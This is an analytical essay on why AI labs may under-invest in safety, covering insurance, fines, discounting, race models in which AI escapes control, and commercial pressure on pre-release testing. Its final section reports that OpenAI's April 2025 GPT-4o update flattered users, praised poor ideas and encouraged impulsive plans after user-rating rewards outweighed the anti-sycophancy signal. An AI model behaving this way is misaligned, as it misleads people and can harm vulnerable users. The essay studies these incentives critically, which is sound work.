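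In January 2026, standard clauses excluding generative AI became available for insurers to copy into their policies, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, Bloomberg Law reported in *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. These exclusions mostly concern ordinary businesses that use AI, and many of those businesses' losses were still covered. In *A-Eye On Coverage* (2026), the law firm Jones Day listed accidents with self-driving cars and discrimination by hiring software among the losses that older kinds of policy may pay for.

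Insurers worry mainly about many claims arriving at once. A fire insurer can survive because houses in different towns rarely burn on the same day, but thousands of businesses may depend on the same AI model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

The labs can buy only a small part of the cover they might need. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026). That is one two-millionth of the loss in the example. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so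 he has reason to stress the shortage, but the established insurers' exclusions also suggest that cover is scarce.

Insurers avoid risks they can't price, including some that turn out to be small, so the shortage of insurance doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. It does mean a law requiring full cover for catastrophic risk would work as a ban, at least for now. A law requiring partial cover could still help, because insurers often test a model before covering it. But an insurer can go bankrupt too, so if a disaster is large enough, it has the same reason as the lab to ignore further losses.

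Some people in the industry want the American government to cover the largest losses. The United States has had a similar arrangement for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to carry insurance and limits their liability. Weil opposes copying it for AI. Such a guarantee would help victims, but it would move even more of the financial risk from the companies to the public.

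### Fines and revenue

A regulator can demand precautions whether or not a company could pay for a disaster, and the fines for disobeying vary greatly. Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

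For a lab with revenue of $50 billion a year, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Californian maximum would be $1 million, or about what the lab takes in every ten minutes. A company that stood to gain $400 million from a release would not give up the release to avoid a $1 million fine.

A lab may still obey the American laws, because a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and help people who sue it. European regulators can also restrict a model or take it off the market, which could cost the lab far more than the fine. But all these fines are for breaking rules, so a company that follows every rule pays nothing for the danger that remains. Shavell pointed out this limit of safety regulation in 1986. In the example, the lab could publish an honest estimate of 1 in 10,000, obey California's law and release the model.

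### Losses that lie in the future

A company may also give a loss less weight because it is years away. Economists usually use "discounting" only in this sense. At an annual discount rate *r*, a loss of *L* in *t* years counts today as *L* / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

The discount rate greatly affects how much a distant loss counts. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that models of whole economies typically use about 5% a year, while experiments on individuals give an average of about 33%, though that average is very uncertain. At 5%, an expected loss of $10 billion counts as $7.8 billion if it is five years off and $2.3 billion if it is thirty years off. At 33%, it counts as $2.4 billion at five years and $1.9 million at thirty.

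Time discounting therefore explains the labs' conduct poorly if the danger is close, as several of their leaders believe. A 5% annual discount rate reduces the weight given to a loss five years away by about a fifth, whereas the limit on what the company can lose reduces it by 99% in the worked example. Discounting matters more for managers who think only about the next funding round, or for people who expect the danger decades from now.

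Growiec and Prettner add that the risk of extinction itself makes people impatient. Someone who may not live to enjoy a benefit has reason to prefer a smaller one now. People who care about their descendants have less reason to be impatient because of their own mortality, since their children will enjoy what they leave behind, but extinction would kill the children too. In the model, with a stable population and no other reason for impatience, a benefit *t* years away has a weight of (1 − *M*)^*t*, where *M* is the yearly chance of extinction. A benefit thirty years away counts for 74% of its value if that chance is 1%, and 21% if it is 5%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

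They allow an exception for people who believe a particular measure would lower the risk. This exception is very large, since hardly anyone pays for prevention without believing it might work. Whether their paradox holds depends on how long the danger lasts. If it continues forever at 10% a year, humanity can expect about ten more years, and halving the risk adds ten. At 1% a year, halving the risk adds a hundred years, so prevention is worth less when the danger is greater. But many people who worry about AI expect a single dangerous period followed by relative safety. In that case, removing a 10% chance of losing the whole future is worth ten times as much as removing a 1% chance, so greater danger makes prevention more attractive.

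### Executives would die too

A catastrophe could also kill AI executives and their families, so they may already seem to have every reason to avoid one.

Executives' own deaths add little to the calculation when the risk is small. An executive who valued her life at $1 billion would count a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying as an expected loss of $100,000, compared with $10 billion for the world. She would also probably survive some catastrophes, since one that killed 100 million people would leave about 99% of humanity alive.

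The objection is much stronger against people who think the risk is 10% or 25%. At those odds even a completely selfish executive should hesitate, however much money she might make. Tan explains that she may release the model anyway because she expects to face the same danger if a rival releases one first. Suppose that either release has a 20% chance of killing everyone, that she counts this as a loss of 100, and that being first is worth 10 to her if all goes well. Her expected result is −12 if she releases first (80% of 10, minus 20% of 100) and −20 if the rival does. Both are worse than the zero she would get if nobody released anything, but she does better by 8 if she goes first. If she counts her death as a loss of 1,000, the results are −192 and −200, so the difference is still 8 and the size of the loss doesn't affect her choice.

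This assumes that waiting does nothing to make the rival's release safer. If waiting gave the rival time to cut the risk to 15%, it would give her −15 when she counts the disaster as 100, and she would still go first. When she counts it as 1,000, waiting would give her −150 and going first −192, so she would wait. Fear of death can therefore restrain executives who think their own caution lowers the risk.

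Counting more of the losses from a catastrophe can also push companies to hurry, because it gives a leader more reason to release before a rival she trusts less. If she believes that her own release carries a 20% risk and the rival's 25%, her advantage from going first rises from 13 to 58 as the loss she counts grows from 100 to 1,000.

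## How competition rewards speed

The executive who released a dangerous model to get ahead of a rival assumed that the rival would release one anyway. If the rival had been willing to wait as long as she did, both would have been better off waiting. Whether competition forces a lab to hurry therefore depends on what its rivals would do if it slowed down. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has several models of this problem.

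### Building or pausing

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game with two players, who could be two labs or two countries. Each decides whether to build a superhumanly capable AI or to pause. If both pause, nothing changes. If either builds, the AI escapes control with probability *q*, and each player loses *D*. If it stays under control, the winner gains *W* and the loser loses *W*. When both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the contest's gains and losses cancel out on average, leaving each player with only the risk of losing *D*.

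The table gives one player's expected payoff when *W* is 10 and *D* is 90.

| What the players do | Expected payoff | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This player builds, the rival pauses | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −*qD* | −4.5 | −18 |
| This player pauses, the rival builds | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −14 | −26 |

Building alone beats a mutual pause when (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, or equivalently, when *q* is below *W* / (*W* + *D*). With these numbers, the threshold is 10%.

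At a 5% risk, a player gets 5 by building and 0 by pausing if the rival pauses. If the rival builds, the player gets −4.5 by building and −14 by pausing. Building is better in both cases, so both build and get −4.5, even though each would have got 0 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players who each make their own best choice end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

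At a 20% risk, building is still better if the rival builds (−18 against −26), but pausing is now better if the rival pauses (0 against −10). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either could catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who trusts his partner goes for the stag. Likewise, a mutual pause is stable if each player expects the other to pause, but a race is also stable if each expects the other to build.

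The greater the risk of disaster, the less a player needs to trust its rival in order to pause. A player should pause if the chance that the rival pauses is greater than (1 − *q*)*W* / *qD*. When the risk of disaster is 20%, that chance has to be at least 44%. When the risk is 12%, just above the threshold, the chance has to be at least 81%.

This matters for the common claim that the labs cannot stop. The essay quotes the commentator Hunter Ash: "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." He argues that deterrence would fail unless the probability of disaster were well above 50%. In this game, the threshold reaches 50% only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. For someone who shares Amodei's 25% estimate, building alone is worse than a mutual pause if disaster is more than three times as bad as winning is good. At 10%, disaster has to be more than nine times as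 bad.

Below the threshold, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. "We cannot stop" correctly describes their incentives, and an agreement to stop would need penalties to survive, because inspections alone would not change those incentives. Above the threshold, each player wants to stop if the other does, so "we cannot stop" means that the rival can't be trusted to stop. That may be true, but inspections could change it.

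The weak point of this argument is that nobody knows *W* or *D*. Most people would think extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning a market is good, but an executive who expects AI to save her from dying of old age may not. The game also assumes that one player's gain is the other's loss. If winning were instead worth 20 and losing −10, both building at a 5% risk would give each player 0.25 on average. That is slightly more than both pausing would give them, so neither would want a treaty.

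### Adding rivals

A lab can also gain speed by taking fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of this. In the model, several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team's capability is the speed it could reach without precautions. Precautions slow a team down, and the fastest team wins. The chance of a disaster that destroys the AI's value depends only on the winner's precautions.

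Suppose several teams are racing to build AI, and the fastest wins. Each team has a random capability between 0 and 1, picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and cares only about winning safely. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. If two teams choose without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster. With three teams the risk is 67%, and with five it is 80%. The risk rises because a precaution benefits a team only if it wins, and each team wins less often as rivals join, but the precaution still slows the team just as much.

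In this model, the average risk is higher when the two teams know both capabilities. The stronger team can then take precautions only up to the size of its lead without losing the race. A team that is far ahead will be careful, but the average lead is only a third, so the average risk rises from 50% to 67%.

The risk also depends on how much each team minds losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* calls this enmity, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same idea. If each of the two uninformed teams valued the other's safe success half as much as its own, both would choose full safety and the risk would vanish. Labs that believe a rival's victory would be terrible therefore make the race more dangerous, whether or not they are right.

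Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds instead that competition between two firms can be more dangerous than competition among ten. In his model, each firm decides how much freedom to give its AI. More freedom makes the firm's product stronger, but if any firm goes beyond some unknown point, it causes a catastrophe for everyone. A firm that gives its AI less freedom than its most reckless rival does weakens its own product without making anyone safer, so all the firms end up equally reckless, at a level set by the firm that most wants to win.

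The number of firms affects how much a small advantage is worth. In the simplest version of the model, a firm's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. If one of two equal firms makes its product 10% stronger, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4%. If one of ten does so, its chance rises from 10% to 10.9%. The added danger is the same in both cases, so the temptation to accept it is greater with two firms, provided that firms value winning much less than avoiding a catastrophe. Polborn also finds that if a slight advantage almost guarantees victory, firms drop all restrictions even for a trivial prize.

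*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects the technology's arrival to leave it worse off.

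A firm might join a race with a negative expected value because staying out could be worse. In an invented example, the firms are equally likely to win, the winner gains 100 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses 50 if there is one. With two firms and a 10% risk of disaster, each firm's expected value is 40 (90% of an even chance at 100, minus 10% of 50). With five firms and a 30% risk, it is −1, so each would prefer that nobody succeeded. But a firm that quits can still be harmed by a disaster that another firm causes. Even if its departure lowered the risk to 25%, its expected value would be −12.5, so it does better by staying. Dziuda gives the same reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works: firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

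This helps explain why lab leaders warn about AI, spend billions on it and ask governments for rules. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a company may support regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that also binds its rivals lets the company spend more on safety without falling behind. A selfish executive and a worried one would ask for the same rule, so we cannot use the theory to judge whether a particular executive is sincere.

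Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that restricting computing power can make disaster more likely. Giving every firm more computing power always makes the technology arrive sooner. But when there are few firms, they also use it to be safer, and the chance of disaster falls. Above the critical number of firms, more computing power raises the chance of disaster.

In all these models, a developer with no rivals is more careful than one with a rival. The models differ on whether a third or a tenth competitor makes matters worse, depending on whether developers are mainly tempted to take resources away from safety or to loosen the restrictions on a product. Real labs face both temptations, so the number of competitors alone is a poor guide to the danger.

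### How much speed the contest adds

Gan tries to quantify a race among three labs. His model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research into stronger models. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, so the labs choose only how fast to go.

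Keeping a powerful model in use is dangerous, and so is training a stronger one. The knowledge gained from a year of safety research cuts the danger from all later models by nearly two thirds. A slower lab is therefore better prepared when it builds the most powerful models, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger from its existing ones. In the main scenario, the better preparation outweighs the longer exposure.

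If any of the three labs causes a catastrophe, they all lose everything. If none does, each keeps a valuable business and one also wins a prize worth half of the total value. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three are tied.

A lab that arrives one month later loses 0.25% of its stake because money is worth more sooner, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize fall, or 2.75% in all. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risks, and reducing this total by 0.01 is worth about 1% of a lab's stake. A lab's delay must therefore reduce the total by more than about 0.0275 to be worthwhile. But when only one of the three labs waits, the total falls a third as far as it would if all three waited. So the lab slows down only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the total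 by more than about 0.083.

If a common rule delays all three labs by a month, their odds of winning don't change. Each loses only the 0.25%, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total danger by more than that. A racing lab would need a reduction 33 times as large to justify the same delay.

In the main scenario, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research, get through the period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint profits, they put in 0.06%, take 69 months and face about a 6% chance of catastrophe. This rule nearly halts research, and the labs finish only because computing power doubles every six months. If a common rule could delay them by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

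The race differs from the common rule because labs compete for the prize and because each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates (the hazard externality). Gan removes each of these forces in turn.

| Forces at work | Computing power for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
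| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs three times the gain in safety before it will give up any given advantage, including better odds of winning the prize. So even within the model, it would be a mistake to say that competition causes 91% of the danger.

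The model's inputs are judgements made for a scenario, not estimates from data. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs in his model chose to put 50% of their computing power into research. The model can therefore show only how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this hard, and isn't evidence that real labs do.

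The results also depend on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when it is counted first, 20% when it is counted second and 44% on average. If the chance is below about 12%, the labs in Gan's model would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize, because impatience and the hazard externality would be enough. Someone who accepts the researchers' median estimate of 10% could therefore doubt that the contest matters much. Gan replies that the surveys cover AI in general, while his figure is for a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous.

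One lab's restraint achieves little by comparison. If a single lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A reduction of 18 percentage points is still large, but the lab that slows down gives up most of its chance at the prize to achieve it.

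More safety research helps less than one might expect. If every lab devotes 25% of its computing power to safety, racing labs respond by raising their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. If the labs followed a common rule with the same safety share, the chance would be 4.1%. Gan therefore expects the race to continue under the White House Accord, which covers safety controls but not speed.

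His model supports the view that extra rivals increase the danger. In it, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Each lab has its own computing power, so a new lab adds to the total instead of dividing it.

### When rivals can respond

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and keep to it, but real labs can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can change speed at any moment. In this model, safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a steady pace, slower than full-speed development. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. While it is ahead, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. Each firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers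 its rival's.

The outcome depends on how high the hazard is, as an invented example shows. Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by 15%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard is constant once development gets ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow by 5% a year. If both develop only as fast as safety advances, they grow by 2.5%.

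- If the hazard is below 2.5% a year, the firms race. The extra growth is worth more to them than the danger, and no promise to keep pace with safety would hold.
- Between 2.5% and 10%, both racing and restraint are stable. Each firm keeps pace if it expects the other to, and races if it expects a race.
- Above 10%, permanent racing is no longer stable. A firm in the lead would sometimes slow down even against a rival that never does, because slowing to the pace of safety costs it 10% a year in growth and removes a larger danger.

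When the hazard is moderate, the firms' situation resembles a stag hunt. When it is low, both firms prefer racing together to slowing down together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and better trust between them would not protect the public. They would freely choose a hazard of 2% a year, which adds up to an 18% chance of disaster within a decade, because they count only their own lost profits.

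Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain in this model. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the two thresholds would fall from 2.5% and 10% to 1% and 4%, because firms would give up less growth by keeping pace with safety. In Gan's model, by contrast, more safety research makes labs race harder. Under an agreement, safety research could therefore help firms hold back, while unregulated rivals might offset part of its benefits by going faster.

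Fudenberg and Koh also give a reason to think that fear can sometimes slow a race. In their model, the leader makes everyone safer by slowing down, so a greater danger gives it more reason to do so. The executive in Tan's argument, by contrast, could not reduce the danger by waiting. Which account fits depends on how far ahead the leader is. A lab can reduce the danger a lot by pausing if it has a year's lead, but only a little if its rival is a week behind.

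Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. A lab may have a powerful model for months before outsiders learn about it. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm that secretly switches to full speed builds a lead before its rival can react. The rival can then switch to full speed too, but it can't go any faster, so the first firm stays ahead. If the delay is long enough, the firm gains more from its lead than it loses by ending the mutual restraint.

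With a discount rate of 10% and a hazard of 3% a year, the firms in the example can sustain restraint only if the delay is shorter than about eleven months. If the hazard is 5%, the delay can be nearly five years. Below 2.5%, the firms cannot sustain restraint even with perfect openness, and above 10%, they can sustain it with any amount of secrecy. Openness therefore matters most when the danger is just large enough to make the firms want to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each lab could shorten the delay.

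Information makes the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* less careful because they choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other. Learning that a rival is close only shows them how much safety they must give up to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, can punish a rival that speeds up, provided they can see it. A one-time look at a rival's strength may therefore be harmful, while continuous monitoring under an agreement helps.

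Publishing research goes further than monitoring. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. He concedes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals would read them too. His model is also limited to loss of control, so it doesn't cover how published findings would help people who want to misuse AI.

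### What the models leave out

Most of these models have one prize, and their results depend heavily on how much an early lead is worth. If Gan makes the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates, racing labs cut their research from 50% to about 8% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If he makes it twice as sensitive, research rises to the maximum of 95%. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, describes two views of artificial general intelligence. In the first, rivals erode the leader's advantage by imitating it, as happened with earlier technologies. In the second, the leader might be able to make its advantage permanent. A lab's expectation of a lasting lead can drive the race even if it is wrong.

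The players in these models also know the odds of disaster, but in real life those odds are the main thing in dispute, and confident numbers can be badly wrong. Polborn cites the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was prepared to stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so they went ahead. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists were using the right theory. The designers of an early hydrogen bomb were using the wrong one. They had misjudged one ingredient of the fuel, and the bomb exploded with two and a half times the force they had predicted.

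Disagreement about the risk can start a race that labs could have avoided if they had all held the more worried view. In the build-or-pause game, suppose one lab puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. The first lab builds whatever the other does. The second would prefer a mutual pause, but it knows its rival will build, so it builds too, since by its own estimate the payoff is −18 if it builds and −26 if it pauses alone. Two labs that both believed 20% could have kept a pause. Experts' estimates differ widely, so disagreement may be a bigger obstacle to restraint than greed. If so, persuading the most optimistic lab would do more good than frightening the others further.

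Finally, these models treat each firm as a single player with a single goal, usually profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about losses to society. Real labs involve people with different interests. An investor with equal shares in all the leading labs gains little when one overtakes another, and would do better if all of them slowed down. A founder whose fortune and reputation depend on one lab gains much more if it wins. Models with one player per lab leave out cases where a lab goes faster than many of its own staff want, or slows down because they refuse to go on.

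## Commercial pressure on safety testing

A frontier lab pays its safety testers from the same income as the rest of its staff, and that income depends on releasing new models. Extra weeks of testing therefore cost money, and the cost has grown as labs have signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

### Revenue and computing bills

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.6 billion a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. It also had about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months of 30 September. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, slightly less than those payments.

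Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic cannot cancel several of its largest computing deals, but many of its customers can stop spending at any time. This makes a sales shortfall financially dangerous. If a lab expects $60 billion in revenue and owes $50 billion for computing regardless, a 20% shortfall turns an expected $10 billion surplus into a $2 billion deficit.

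Anthropic has enough money for now. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and it raised more than $100 billion in November. The commercial pressure comes mainly from later payments, which the company can meet only if its revenue keeps growing.

OpenAI earns less than Anthropic, loses far more and has committed to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In the spring of 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, warned colleagues that the company might struggle to pay for future computing unless revenue grew faster, according to City AM's *OpenAI fails to hit growth targets ahead of IPO*.

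Reports disagree about OpenAI's revenue. They mostly use annualized revenue, which projects a full year's revenue from a recent short period. Friar put it above $20 billion for 2025, and Bloomberg's sources put it above $40 billion in August 2026. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources for a figure near $70 billion. Reuters then reported $50 billion for September, and the Wall Street Journal reported in December that the figure was still $50 billion at the end of November, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

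According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, investors had reached $70 billion by adding OpenAI's reported 70% growth to the August figure, although OpenAI calculates annualized revenue differently. The lower figure of $50 billion is more believable because OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year. A growing company could end such a quarter at an annualized rate of $50 billion, but hardly at $70 billion.

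The November figure was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. The Journal's sources blamed the shortfall largely on the weak reception of the company's newest model, GPT-6.2. If a better model would have closed the gap, each month without it cost OpenAI about $1 billion in revenue. That estimate is high, since some customers would only delay buying, but it gives an idea of what a month of extra testing can cost. Investors also react quickly. Shares in SoftBank, a major backer of OpenAI, fell by as much as 10% after the Journal's report, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

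### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders together held about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and the listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. An employee who argues for delaying a release may therefore be arguing against her own financial interests and those of her colleagues.

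Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the company's co-founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity. Each would still keep about $4 billion. The pledge makes personal greed a weaker explanation of their decisions, but it doesn't remove the incentive to raise the share price, because founders who hope to do good with the money will want more to give.

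The founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board, so public shareholders cannot order the founders to hurry. The founders could choose more testing and lower profits, but a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and to keep staff who own shares.

In its prospectus for potential investors, Anthropic wrote that new models drive usage and therefore revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Anthropic also described safety work as "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. In one sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of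 the computing power Anthropic used for AI research. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay calling for slower development.

Anthropic warned investors that AI progress could outpace its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company added that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after deployment and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

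These warnings are weak evidence about how Anthropic tests its models. Companies that go public commonly list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They do so partly because investors can sue over an undisclosed risk. The passage on frequent releases is more informative because it describes how Anthropic's business already works.

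Anthropic also told investors that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI. It is probably right about failures that customers notice, such as a model leaking their data or deleting their files. A bank has good reason to pay more for a model that does neither. But customers have little reason to pay for a lower risk of a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, so the market rewards testing for that risk much less than testing for failures that customers notice.

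### What a test needs before a release

A pre-release evaluation tests whether a model can or tends to do something dangerous before the company releases it to customers. The evaluation needs time, access to the right model, a result that would stop the release, and someone with the power to stop it. A fixed launch date can undermine each of these.

Testers need time to learn how to bring out a model's abilities. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times in 2025 that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If testers have a 2% chance of finding a particular fault on any given day, they have a 97% chance of finding it in six months, but only a 13% chance in a week. When training finishes late and the launch date doesn't change, testing is the easiest stage to shorten.

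Testers also need access to the version that customers will get. If that version isn't ready, they have to test an earlier one and hope that the remaining training changes nothing important. Former OpenAI staff told the Financial Times that the company had tested earlier versions in this way, and OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical. Some tests also require weeks of skilled work, because testers must train the model further to find out what a determined criminal could make it do.

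A company should decide what result would stop a release before testing begins. Otherwise, it has to decide how bad is too bad when it already wants to launch. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had used some checks, including those for deception, more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

Finally, somebody has to be able to say no to a launch without losing their job or influence. This is harder once the company has booked the event and told customers the date. Staff also need to know what the rules are. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Obsolete that, even from the inside, it was hard to find out which safety measures the company had promised, whether it had carried them out and who was in charge of them.

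Testers could look for faults forever, so a launch date can help by giving everyone a reason to finish, provided it can move. It harms safety when managers treat it as fixed and cut back testing to meet it.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too much. It praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

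The fault came from reinforcement learning, where OpenAI combines several reward signals to score each answer. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Training can favor flattery without anyone intending it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64.

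Most signals before the launch were favourable. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions and in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

The objections came from people who had talked to the model at length. A member of Model Behavior, the OpenAI team that looks after ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the version "felt off". Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. OpenAI agrees that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

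The difference matters because a vague concern is easier to overrule than a specific one. Neither account is conclusive, since the employees spoke anonymously and OpenAI has an interest in appearing surprised. By both accounts, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published guidelines discouraged it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and launched it because users had liked it in an A/B test. It later called this the wrong decision. Framing the question that way put the burden on the objectors to prove that the model was unsafe. OpenAI also treated the A/B test as an answer to their objection, but the test couldn't distinguish a flattering model from a good one, because most people enjoy flattery and would rate both highly.

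An A/B test can also miss harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, though this doesn't mean ChatGPT caused their condition. A trial with 10,000 users would include only about seven such people, too few to noticeably affect the average, and some of them might have given the model a thumbs-up for agreeing with a delusion.

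Users complained at once. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and it restored the previous version within about two days. It then promised to block launches over faults such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence for them rested on judgement and the A/B test results were good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

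Commercial pressure influenced the launch through what the company measured; none of these accounts describes a rival's deadline that forced it. By then, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and a test based on it favoured the flattering version.

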